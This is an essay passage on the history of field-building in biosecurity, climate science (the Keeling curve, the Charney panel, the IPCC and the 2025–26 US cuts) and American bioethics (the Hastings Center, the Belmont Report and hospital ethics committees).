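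The field was late to start deliberately recruiting young people. In 2012 the centre began its Emerging Leaders fellowship, which people working in science, medicine or government could join without leaving their jobs. Later programmes, several supported by Coefficient Giving, place fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Recruits therefore don't have to commit their whole career to one danger. But one foundation now supplies much of the private money, which leaves the field vulnerable to the kind of loss the nuclear field suffered when MacArthur stopped funding it.

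The federal government remained a far larger employer until the Trump administration began closing posts in 2025. By that spring, nobody worked in the White House pandemic office that Congress had created after COVID-19. Gerald Parker, who had spoken at Henderson's symposium in 1999 as head of the army's biodefence laboratory, took charge of biosecurity on the National Security Council early in 2025 and resigned in July. In August the health department cancelled 22 BARDA projects, worth nearly $500 million, for vaccines based on mRNA, the technology Moderna had used.

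Part of the reason was a backlash against the people who had managed the pandemic. Jay Bhattacharya, who had campaigned against lockdowns in 2020, became director of the NIH in 2025. The Hopkins centre and two partners had also run Event 201, an exercise about an imaginary coronavirus, in October 2019, and conspiracy theorists claimed this showed that the organisers had planned the real pandemic.

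Most new biosecurity jobs have been outside government. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science opened in Geneva in 2024 to improve the screening of DNA orders. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have hired biologists to test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and Coefficient Giving lists a biosecurity staff of eleven. None of these employers can investigate an outbreak or order 300 million doses of vaccine, so the government will still need its own specialists who know whom to contact in the next epidemic.

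## Climate science: agreement on the risk came long before action

The scientists who first tracked the rise of carbon dioxide waited about thirty years for the kind of attention that the biosecurity group at Johns Hopkins received after three, when an attack made officials want its advice. They were oceanographers, chemists and weather forecasters, and nobody had recruited them to warn about global warming. Agencies with other purposes funded their work, and hardly any officials were asking the question that brought them together.

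In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal could warm the planet, because it releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the earth's surface gives off. For the next half-century most scientists who considered the idea assumed that the oceans would absorb the extra gas. In 1957 Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess published a paper that cast doubt on this assumption. They wrote that human beings were "now carrying out a large-scale geophysical experiment". They seem to have been more curious than alarmed, since they added that the experiment might teach scientists a good deal about weather and climate if somebody documented it properly.

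### Keeling's struggle to keep measuring

Charles David Keeling, a young chemist at Caltech, had found that air collected far from cities and forests nearly always contained about 310 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested that Keeling measure it continuously at new stations in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Revelle preferred a big survey of the air and oceans every ten years or so. Keeling took the job Revelle offered him at Scripps but kept Wexler's support. He began measuring at Mauna Loa in 1958.

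Within a few years he had shown that the concentration fell each northern summer as plants grew, rose again in winter, and ended each year slightly higher than the last. It was rising about half as fast as it would have if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed in the air.

*The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes how hard it was to keep the measurements going. Its second author, Ralph Keeling, is Charles Keeling's son and now runs the programme, so the account is sympathetic, but it draws on decades of letters and grant proposals. Congressional budget cuts interrupted the measurements in 1964. A year later, Revelle, Charles Keeling and three colleagues wrote a report for President Johnson's science advisers, recommending that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue the measurements for several decades. Within weeks, a Weather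 Bureau manager invited a Swedish expert to help start a separate programme, in a letter that did not mention the collaborators. The manager told Charles Keeling that the change would free creative scientists like him for other work.

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and at NOAA, the agency that had absorbed the Weather Bureau, tried to move all the CO2 measurements to NOAA. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, the Department of Energy rescued Keeling's programme, though at one point the programme had to promise two new discoveries a year. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that the NSF stopped contributing around 2010 and that the annual budget fell from about $700,000 to $350,000. A private grant of $500,000 over five years then eased the shortfall.

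Monitoring carbon dioxide was less routine than the officials supposed, though they could reasonably argue that it suited a government agency better than a researcher on two-year grants. In the early 1970s Keeling's group discovered that every reading it had taken was 2.5 to 4 parts per million too low, because its reference gases contained no oxygen. The real concentration was then rising by only about 1 part per million a year, so if several teams had taken turns with different instruments, critics could easily have blamed the rise on the equipment.

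### Forecasters who became climate modellers

Climate modellers found money more easily, because governments wanted better weather forecasts. After the Second World War the American armed forces paid for a project at Princeton, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to calculate the weather on an early computer. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the history of the UN's climate panel, explains that forecasters had until then drawn their maps by hand and relied on their own judgement.

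The same equations can also simulate climate. A forecaster runs the model for a few days from today's weather, while a climate modeller runs it for simulated years, until the starting weather no longer matters, and averages the results. The modeller then doubles the carbon dioxide, runs the model again and compares the averages. In 1955 the Weather Bureau set up a group under Joseph Smagorinsky to build such models, and he soon recruited Syukuro Manabe from Tokyo. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, which opened in 1960, also grew out of efforts to improve forecasts. CPR News' *As the Trump administration targets NCAR, scientists rally to defend the 'mothership'* (2026) traces it to a National Academy of Sciences committee, which concluded in 1958 that better forecasts required a better understanding of the atmosphere.

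Weather forecasting was excellent interim work for climate modellers. It paid for computers and staff, and it let them test part of their physics against real weather every day, much as ordinary outbreaks kept Langmuir's epidemiologists in practice. They learned less from it about oceans and ice, which affect the climate over fifty years far more than they affect the next few days' weather.

### How nine scientists reached 1.5 to 4.5°C

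In July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, sent him a memo about carbon dioxide, according to All Our Yesterdays, a blog on climate history. Carter was promoting synthetic fuel made from coal, which would have made the problem worse. In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the warnings.

Charney, Arakawa and seven other scientists met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, addressed the narrow question of how much the surface would warm if carbon dioxide doubled and the climate had time to settle. They declined to forecast how much fuel people would burn because they did not consider themselves competent to do so.

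Some of the answer is simple physics. Doubled carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre. In a draft memoir, Hansen (2024), whose group at NASA had built one of the models, calculates that this alone would warm the planet by 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. If these feedbacks turn each degree of warming into a further *f* degrees, and those into more again, the total is:

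warming = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

With a feedback factor *f* of 0.2 the planet warms by 1.5°C, at 0.6 by 3°C, and at 0.73 by 4.5°C. The upper end is much harder to pin down because a small error in estimating a strong feedback greatly changes the predicted warming.

To estimate the feedbacks, the panel compared five model runs, only one of which had been published. Three from Manabe's group gave warming of about 3, 3 and 2°C, and two from James Hansen gave 3.5 and 3.9°C. Hansen recalls that Charney was happy about the disagreement because he could see how different assumptions had produced it.

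The panel concluded that Manabe's models probably carried too little water vapour to high altitudes and Hansen's too much. Manabe's first two runs also had too little snow and ice, and Hansen's had too much. The panel therefore took Manabe's lowest figure, 2°C, as a lower bound, and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as an upper bound. To allow for unknown errors, it then subtracted 0.5°C from the lower bound and added 1°C to the upper bound, where high clouds made the models less certain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most likely value near 3°C. The panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses".

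Later assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, reached very similar figures:

| Assessment | Range for doubled carbon dioxide | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | near 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

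The range hardly moved for 34 years while the models changed completely, which is slightly suspicious. In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that scientists had become anchored to the old numbers and kept changing what the numbers meant. The narrower range of 2021 is better supported, because it relied on past climates and measured warming as well as models. Some scientists still think it is too low, including Hansen and several colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the true figure is nearer 4.8°C.

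The temperature record allows a rough check of the panel's estimate. Carbon dioxide rose from 334 parts per million in 1979 to about 427 in 2025, which is 35% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. At 3°C per doubling, that rise would eventually cause about 1.1°C of warming, and the world has warmed by about 1°C so far. The match is partly luck, since other greenhouse gases have added to the warming while the oceans and air pollution have held it back. But the panel was clearly right that the effect would not be negligible.

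It also warned that the oceans could hide the problem by delaying the warming for decades. In his foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

### From Villach to the Senate

The Department of Energy started a research programme on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, and many American climate scientists came to depend on it. In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut the programme and replaced its director. Representative Al Gore, who had taken a class from Revelle at Harvard, held hearings that helped save much of the programme. Hansen has said that his group lost its funding from the department that year, after he published a forecast of warming that made the front page of the *New York Times*.

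Scientists reached international agreement in October 1985, at a meeting in Villach, Austria. Speaking only for themselves, they concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped to negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and wanted another on climate. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) uses documents and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. He had worked for the IPCC but is willing to criticise it.

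In July 1986 Tolba's agency joined the World Meteorological Organization and an international council of scientific unions in setting up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had six distinguished members, including Manabe and the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who later complained that it had "no money and no muscle". The Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that scientists weren't qualified to decide how much warming is tolerable, and that no general threshold had a sound scientific basis.

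On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming trend was real and that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Newspapers around the world reported his testimony. A few days later, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, a target that a small group of energy experts had worked out there.

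The IPCC held its first session in November 1988, but Agrawala shows that the World Meteorological Organization's council had asked for an intergovernmental body by June 1987, a year before Hansen testified. The hot summer of 1988 and the testimony probably drew more attention to the new panel, which people often mistakenly treat as a result of that summer.

### A panel that governments could oversee

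Tolba had written to the American secretary of state to urge action, so American agencies had to agree on a reply. The Department of Energy said it couldn't accept the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. It may also have resented the competition, since it had been trying to recruit many of the same scientists for its own assessment. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were more sympathetic to a treaty but wanted governments to settle the scientific disputes first.

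An intergovernmental panel suited the White House, which gained time; the Department of Energy, which got its officials involved; and supporters of a treaty, who got a process that might lead to one. The United States also wanted to stop Tolba from controlling the climate issue the way he had controlled the ozone issue. Governments created the IPCC partly to reassert control over the scientists, according to a timeline published by Open Philanthropy.

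Other governments had their own reason to agree. The Villach group had come mostly from rich countries. When the climate scientist Stephen Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, didn't trust assessments they hadn't taken part in.

Scientists gained an audience that could not easily disown their findings. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. In return, scientists gave up some control, because government delegates approve the summaries line by line. This slows the work and gives critics a reason to call the results political. The Americans also chaired the group that discussed policy responses and, according to *Origin and Design*, used that position to argue that nothing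 urgent was needed. The same chapter suggests that this may have protected the scientific group, because the political arguments took place elsewhere.

Agrawala thinks the evidence for warming in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the ozone convention that year. But the climate scientists lacked a group of influential governments that already wanted a treaty. Another ten years of measurements would not have created such a group, because cutting emissions meant changing how every large economy got its energy.

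### Opponents from the same laboratories

Three physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Robert Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that Hansen now ran. William Nierenberg, a Manhattan Project veteran, was still director of Scripps, where Keeling worked. All three had made their careers during the Cold War boom in physics, and ministers and journalists took them seriously. In 1989 their institute published a report that attributed much of the recent warming to the sun, and they briefed officials in the first Bush White House.

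In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the institute's campaign and argue that its founders had come to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. They also blame Nierenberg for the tone of the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), written by a committee he chaired. That report reprinted parts of the Charney panel's findings but advised patience. His defenders reply that the whole committee approved it and that many scientists were just as cautious at the time.

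The IPCC's procedures gave the institute a chance to attack its work. In late 1995 government delegates accepted a statement that humans had a "discernible" influence on climate, and the American scientist Benjamin Santer then revised his chapter in response to comments. In June 1996 Seitz accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. The IPCC's leaders answered that Santer had followed the rules, but he spent much of that year defending himself. Later evidence strongly supported his conclusion.

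Industry was better funded. Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and lobbied against binding emissions cuts until 2002. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

There is some evidence that the scientists warned too early and gave their opponents time to prepare. Exxon began its own research on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s, after its scientists had followed the academic work. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that most of the company's warming projections had been accurate. Exxon therefore knew the subject well by the time it joined the campaign against regulation.

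But the dates suggest that the prospect of regulation mattered more. The main campaigns did not begin until 1989, years after Revelle's paper, the report to President Johnson and the Charney report. They also made little use of Exxon's research, because they mainly argued that the science was uncertain, which took little preparation. The ozone case supports this. After chemists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could damage the ozone layer, the manufacturers also organised against regulation. In 1987 governments still agreed to cut production, partly because the largest producers, unlike coal and oil companies, expected to sell substitutes.

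Early warning also harmed the scientists because they had to argue for costly action before anyone could see the damage, as the Charney panel had predicted. Opponents could cite any cold winter as evidence against warming.

The public split along party lines more slowly. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 roughly three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think many Republicans were reacting against Democrats such as Gore, though the usual explanation is organised denial. They studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it far more than organised sceptics did. If they are right, some Republicans may have become less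 willing to listen to the scientists because of Gore, who had been their most useful ally in the 1980s.

### Too few economists and engineers?

By 1988 climate scientists were close to being an epistemic community on the causes of warming, but not on the remedies. They had measurements, models and an agreed range of warming estimates, but nobody had prepared comparable work on how to cut emissions, who should pay or what would replace coal. As a result, they could describe the problem much better than they could help a minister choose a policy.

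Research funding followed the same pattern. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool examined 4.3 million grants from 333 funders for a 2020 paper. They found that between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received 8.7 times as much money for climate research as the social sciences. Research on the social side of cutting emissions, such as politics, behaviour and incentives, received only 0.12% of all research funding.

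The figures overstate the imbalance in the number of researchers, because a satellite costs more than a survey. They also group engineering with the natural sciences, so they can't show whether funders neglected technology. Publication counts avoid the distortion from differences in research costs. In 2019 Andrew Oswald and Nicholas Stern counted articles on climate change in nine leading general economics journals and found 57 among about 77,000. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most cited, had published none. Economists did write about climate in specialist journals, but those articles counted for less when young researchers looked for jobs.

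For technology, government budgets are more informative. Rich countries cut public spending on energy research by about half in real terms between 1980 and the late 1990s, while climate scientists were reaching agreement. Oil had become cheap again, which influenced finance ministries more than the Charney report did.

But more economists might not have meant faster action. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate, and Thomas Schelling both contributed to the 1983 report and advised patience. In Nordhaus's early models, the best policy began with only modest cuts, because he assumed that future generations would be richer and that damage far in the future should count for less. There was probably a greater shortage of people who could make clean energy cheaper and design policies that voters would accept. An early field-builder could have funded such work at little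 cost in the 1970s, though people trained in it would have found few jobs after oil prices fell.

The Charney panel was right to be cautious about predicting how society would behave. It estimated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Emissions have grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1979, so the doubling is still decades away.

### What the early science made possible

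Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since the Charney panel met, so the science didn't lead to prompt action. Defenders of the science argue that the right comparison is with what would have happened without it, when governments would have started even later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for the 1992 convention, which led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with the 3 to 3.5°C forecast when governments signed the Paris Agreement.

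Climate research helped to make solar power cheap. After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt in 1976 to less than 40 cents by 2019. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Gregory Nemet, 2019) traces this decline. American researchers developed the early cells, largely for satellites, and oil shortages in the 1970s led to more funding. But much of the later decline came after Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000. This created a market large enough for Chinese manufacturers to build huge factories. German politicians wanted to reduce emissions as well as to replace nuclear power, and without decades of climate research they would have had much less reason to make consumers pay for expensive solar panels.

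Climate scientists can therefore claim some indirect credit. Their early warning created a reason to subsidise alternatives to fossil fuels, though cheap alternatives took about forty years to develop. Engineers, manufacturers and German electricity customers contributed most to that development, and cheaper batteries and wind turbines depended on many people who did not follow climate science.

### Cuts to American climate research in 2025 and 2026

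In 2025 the Trump administration began to dismantle parts of the American climate research system. In April it dismissed nearly 400 volunteer authors of the next National Climate Assessment, a report required by a 1990 law on the effects of warming in the United States. At the end of June it took down the website that held the earlier editions. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention.

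The administration still used expert advice, but it chose different experts. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science, who argued that many warnings were exaggerated. The Environmental Protection Agency cited a draft of the report when it proposed to revoke its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It revoked the finding in February 2026, mostly on legal grounds.

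Courts and Congress have reversed or blocked some of the cuts. In 2025 federal agencies cancelled more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers in many fields, after searching applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". Lower courts restored almost all of the money, and on 17 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026). The administration also asked Congress to close NOAA's research office and stop funding its observatory on Mauna Loa, but Congress refused. Keeling had argued years earlier that NOAA might run into trouble, and that the carbon dioxide record was important enough to justify two sets of measurements.

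NCAR is in more danger. On 16 December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the government would break it up and called it one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism" (Live Science, *Forced closure of premier US weather-modeling institute could endanger millions of Americans*). The centre has about 830 employees. In January 2026 the NSF asked for proposals to distribute its work among other institutions. The request supported the centre's weather research but did not mention climate (Freedman 2026, *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research*). The NSF also planned to transfer the centre's supercomputer, which about 1,500 researchers use, to another operator.

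Some Colorado officials suspect that the White House was punishing their Democratic governor for refusing clemency to a county clerk convicted over a 2020 election data breach. That may well be part of the explanation, but Vought's stated reason was climate research. The centre's old link with weather forecasting has protected only half of its work. Congress had rejected the administration's cuts to the NSF's budget, but Eos' *What Americans Lose If Their National Center for Atmospheric Research Is Dismantled* points out that the congressional spending bill did nothing to keep the centre intact.

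The universities that run NCAR sued in March 2026, and in early June a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from dismantling it. An environmental group filed a second suit on 20 August (Heltzell, 2026, *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*). The climate scientist Angeline Pendergrass of Cornell warned in UP Magazine's *Trump contre la science du climat* that nobody could rebuild the centre's accumulated knowledge even in ten years. Even if a court orders the government to keep the centre open, worried modellers could still leave while the case continues, and their replacements would need years of training.

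## Bioethics: outsiders who were ready when commissions and courts asked

The theologians, philosophers and lawyers who took up medical ethics in the United States around 1970 mainly wanted consent rules, review committees and a place in the medical curriculum. They were asking for much less than climate scientists, who needed governments to change how whole economies got their energy. By the mid-1980s the outsiders had largely got what they wanted, and had replaced doctors as the country's recognised experts on medical ethics. Their field became known as bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology.

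### A subject that organised medicine had dropped

New treatments raised questions that medical training didn't answer. From the early 1960s dialysis could keep people with failed kidneys alive, but there were too few machines, so somebody had to choose which patients to treat. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, which made it unclear when the patient had died. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart.

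The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a code of ethics in 1847, but in 1903 it turned the code into general advice that each doctor could interpret for himself. The change followed a revolt by members, according to Mohr's *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, a review of a 2013 history by the philosopher Robert Baker. In the late nineteenth century the association's leaders had used the code to persecute rivals, including well-educated homoeopaths. Most doctors seem to have preferred the looser version, but when dialysis and ventilators arrived, no body in the profession was willing to take a position on them.

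Prominent surgeons still wanted doctors to keep making the decisions. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a national commission to study the ethics of new medical technology, and Barnard told him that such a commission would be an insult to American doctors. Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, couldn't see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help, since "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Muehlhauser takes this testimony from histories of the field. Mondale kept trying for several years, but the House of Representatives never took up his proposal.

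### The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute

Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who had left academic life to edit a magazine, came across bioethics by accident in the late 1960s. While writing a book on abortion in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine, he kept noticing articles in the medical journals there about new moral problems. In 1969 he and a neighbour, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin, founded a research centre in Hastings-on-Hudson, New York. Callahan recalled in an essay for The Hastings Center that neither had ever run an organisation or raised money, and that they began on the second floor of his house.

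Callahan (2012), in *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*, says that the centre's founders spent the first years raising money, choosing topics and finding people around the country who were interested in them. John D. Rockefeller III was one of the first donors and advised them to stay out of universities. The Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, also contributed. The founders expected to need at most five staff and $500,000 a year. By the end of the 1970s the centre had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million, although Callahan periodically warned his colleagues that the money could run out within months, according to Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019*. The centre ran summer workshops and published the field's leading journal. Mondale was one of its first fellows.

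André Hellegers, a Dutch-born obstetrician and a Catholic, founded the second centre, the Kennedy Institute, within Georgetown University in Washington in 1971. The money came from a foundation run by the Kennedy family, and the student newspaper The Hoya reports that the initial grant was $1.35 million. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

In the institute's early years, articles on medical ethics were hard to find because they were scattered across journals of law, medicine, theology and philosophy. Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics* describes how the institute built a specialist library, published a bibliography and an encyclopedia, and from 1975 taught an annual course for health professionals.

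Most of the recruits came from neighbouring subjects, which shortened the time needed to train them. LeRoy Walters, who directed the institute's bioethics centre, had written his doctorate on the theory of just war. He told an interviewer for HHS, the American health department, that nobody offered courses in medical ethics when he was a student.

Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s (very roughly $60 million to $120 million in 2025 prices). He doesn't show how he reached the figure, but it is plausible. If the Hastings Center's budget rose steadily from almost nothing to $1 million over ten years, it spent about $5 million, and the Kennedy Institute was probably at least as large. Smaller grants paid for teaching elsewhere. The Harvard Crimson's *Medical Ethics To Be Taught In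 an Undergraduate Course* reports that a Kennedy gift of $57,461 and matching federal money supported a course and six fellows at Harvard. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey think bioethics would, in all likelihood, have been "stillborn" without such grants.

### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

In July 1972 a reporter revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in several hundred black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, who did not know what was wrong with them. The scandal led Congress to create the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research two years later. The law allowed no more than five of the commission's eleven members to have done research on human subjects, so most had to be outsiders.

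Congress also told the commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, said in a talk republished by the LSU Medical Research Law Project that the commission could have pointed to existing codes, such as the one American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Instead, the commissioners asked philosophers and theologians, including Walters, to write papers, and in February 1976 they held a retreat at the Belmont conference centre in Maryland.

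*The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) reconstructs the discussion from transcripts and interviews. Karen Lebacqz, a theologian on the commission, proposed seven principles, including respect for people's self-determination, benefit to the individual subject, benefit to others, and fair distribution of burdens. Stephen Toulmin, the staff philosopher, added protection of the weak. Another commissioner, Joseph Brady, then reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice, and "freedom" later became "respect for persons".

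Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, joined the staff that December to write the report. In HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, an interview from 2004, he recalled asking the staff director what the three principles meant. The director said he wasn't sure, and doubted that the commission was either, but that finding out was Beauchamp's job. Beauchamp thought that as the newcomer he had been given "the dregs". The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and made him cut the references to Kant and Mill.

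The government published the Belmont Report in April 1979. It linked each principle to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons requires informed consent, and protection for people who can't give it.
- Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
- Justice requires a fair choice of subjects.

While working on the report, Beauchamp was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with his colleague James Childress. Their publisher gave them a contract without seeing a sentence of it, according to a Bioethics Today piece with the same title as the textbook. The book, published in 1979, sets out four principles: respect for autonomy (people's right to decide for themselves), non-maleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. None automatically outranks the others, so when they conflict, a doctor has to judge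 which matters more in that case.

Historians disagree about how much the Belmont Report changed the law. Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, call it the touchstone of the federal research rules. But Nagai and colleagues conclude that it did not shape the basic rules. The health department first issued those in May 1974, before the commission existed, and revised them in 1981. Nagai and colleagues find a clearer influence on the later rules for gene therapy trials. The commission's less famous reports on fetuses, prisoners and children probably affected regulations more directly. The Belmont Report was more useful for teaching, because it gave review board members a short summary of what to look for. Beauchamp told HHS that the report's lasting fame had been "absolutely unimaginable".

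### Courts, hospitals and medical schools

The courts began asking for help at about the same time. In 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, fell into a coma from which her doctors did not expect her to recover. Her father asked a court for permission to have her ventilator switched off. Robert Veatch, a Harvard-trained ethicist and one of the Hastings Center's first staff members, advised on the case. In March 1976 the state's supreme court ruled in the father's favour, provided that a hospital ethics committee agreed she had no reasonable chance of recovery. The court took the idea of a committee from a paediatrician's article, not from bioethicists.

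Few hospitals followed at first. According to figures Muehlhauser quotes from Baker, a national survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in only 4.3% of hospitals with more than 200 beds. That year a second federal body, the President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine, published a model law for setting up such committees. By 1985, 60% of hospitals had one.

The rise is so steep that the two surveys probably counted somewhat different things. Hospitals also had another reason to form committees. After a baby with Down syndrome died untreated in Indiana in 1982, the Reagan administration threatened to intervene in decisions about disabled newborns, and its 1984 rules encouraged hospitals to set up review committees. Still, hospitals that wanted a committee now had a published model to copy.

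Medical schools changed almost as fast. In 1972 researchers surveyed 102 American medical schools, and none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. Fifteen taught nothing on the subject. By 1984, 84% required a course. Without compulsory teaching there had been no market for textbooks, and many instructors adopted Beauchamp and Childress's textbook. A generation of students and committee members therefore learned to discuss hard cases in terms of the four principles.

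Bioethicists on hospital committees and medical faculties had steadier work than those who advised presidents. Brian and Cook-Deegan count nine national bioethics bodies that the federal government has set up since 1974, all temporary. President Obama's commission ended in January 2017, and neither Trump in his first term nor Biden created another.

### Had American doctors really left the field empty?

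Baker argues that bioethicists gained their authority because the AMA had given up its own. His main evidence is a comparison with Europe, where dialysis and transplants raised the same questions but medical associations had never stopped ruling on ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated directly with the legal authorities over when doctors could end a patient's life. Britain's National Health Service dealt with the shortage of dialysis by quietly refusing it to older patients, without consulting bioethicists. In Baker's account, European bioethicists became second-tier authorities.

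The comparison is good evidence that new technology alone does not create a profession of ethicists, but weaker evidence that the AMA's silence created one, because the United States differed from Europe in other ways. American disputes went to court more often, where judges needed arguments they could cite, and rich American foundations were willing to fund a new field. Beauchamp told HHS he doubted there would have been a National Commission without the civil rights movement. Britain also fits the argument less well than Baker suggests. In 1982 its government chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead an inquiry into test-tube babies and embryo research, although British doctors had kept their authority over medical ethics.

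Some of the newcomers, including Hellegers and Gaylin, were doctors rather than outsiders. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an exposé of unethical experiments by respected researchers. Two years later he chaired the committee that proposed that patients whose brains had died be considered dead. Baker gives dissenters and whistleblowers more credit in a later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*. The AMA had neglected the subject, but some American doctors had worked on it for years.

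Mohr objects that Baker traces the history of formal codes without showing whether they affected what ordinary doctors did. If doctors mostly ignored the code, a better one might have made little difference to patients' care. This does little to weaken Baker's argument, which depends only on doctors having an organisation that could speak for them when the government wanted to negotiate. Mohr also points out that the new experts were convenient, because their guidelines gave hospitals some legal protection and reassured the public, and most doctors could carry on working under them.

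Tuskegee and the Quinlan case explain why demand for bioethics expertise came in the 1970s. The AMA's long silence probably explains why the new experts then met so little organised competition. Elderly British patients died without knowing that anyone had rationed their treatment, so the comparison with Europe doesn't show that Americans would have been better off if doctors had stayed in charge.

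### The first framework stuck

A few people strongly influenced what later bioethicists took for granted. Several times after the retreat, somebody suggested revising the three principles, but the commission's chairman, Kenneth Ryan, refused because that would have restarted the discussion. Beauchamp estimated that the commissioners' debates on the Belmont Report fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

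He had his own complaints about the result. He thought "respect for persons" wrongly combined letting people decide for themselves with protecting those who can't, but he lost that argument. The commissioners said little about justice, which he called "a distant third". They also paid very little attention to social science, although its researchers had to follow the same principles. And they saw taking part in research purely as a burden. In the 1980s people with AIDS demanded places in drug trials because a trial was their best hope of treatment, and nobody had designed the rules for such volunteers.

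Who belonged to the field also affected its ideas. Theologians had led the early discussions, but many secular philosophers joined from 1974 and had little patience with the theologians. Callahan recalled having to persuade the philosophers at his centre even to tolerate theologians at meetings. Many social scientists felt that bioethicists had pushed them aside. Mohr adds that many of the early answers came from Christian moral teaching and a democratic emphasis on individual choice, and that nobody had closely examined whether they suited modern medicine.

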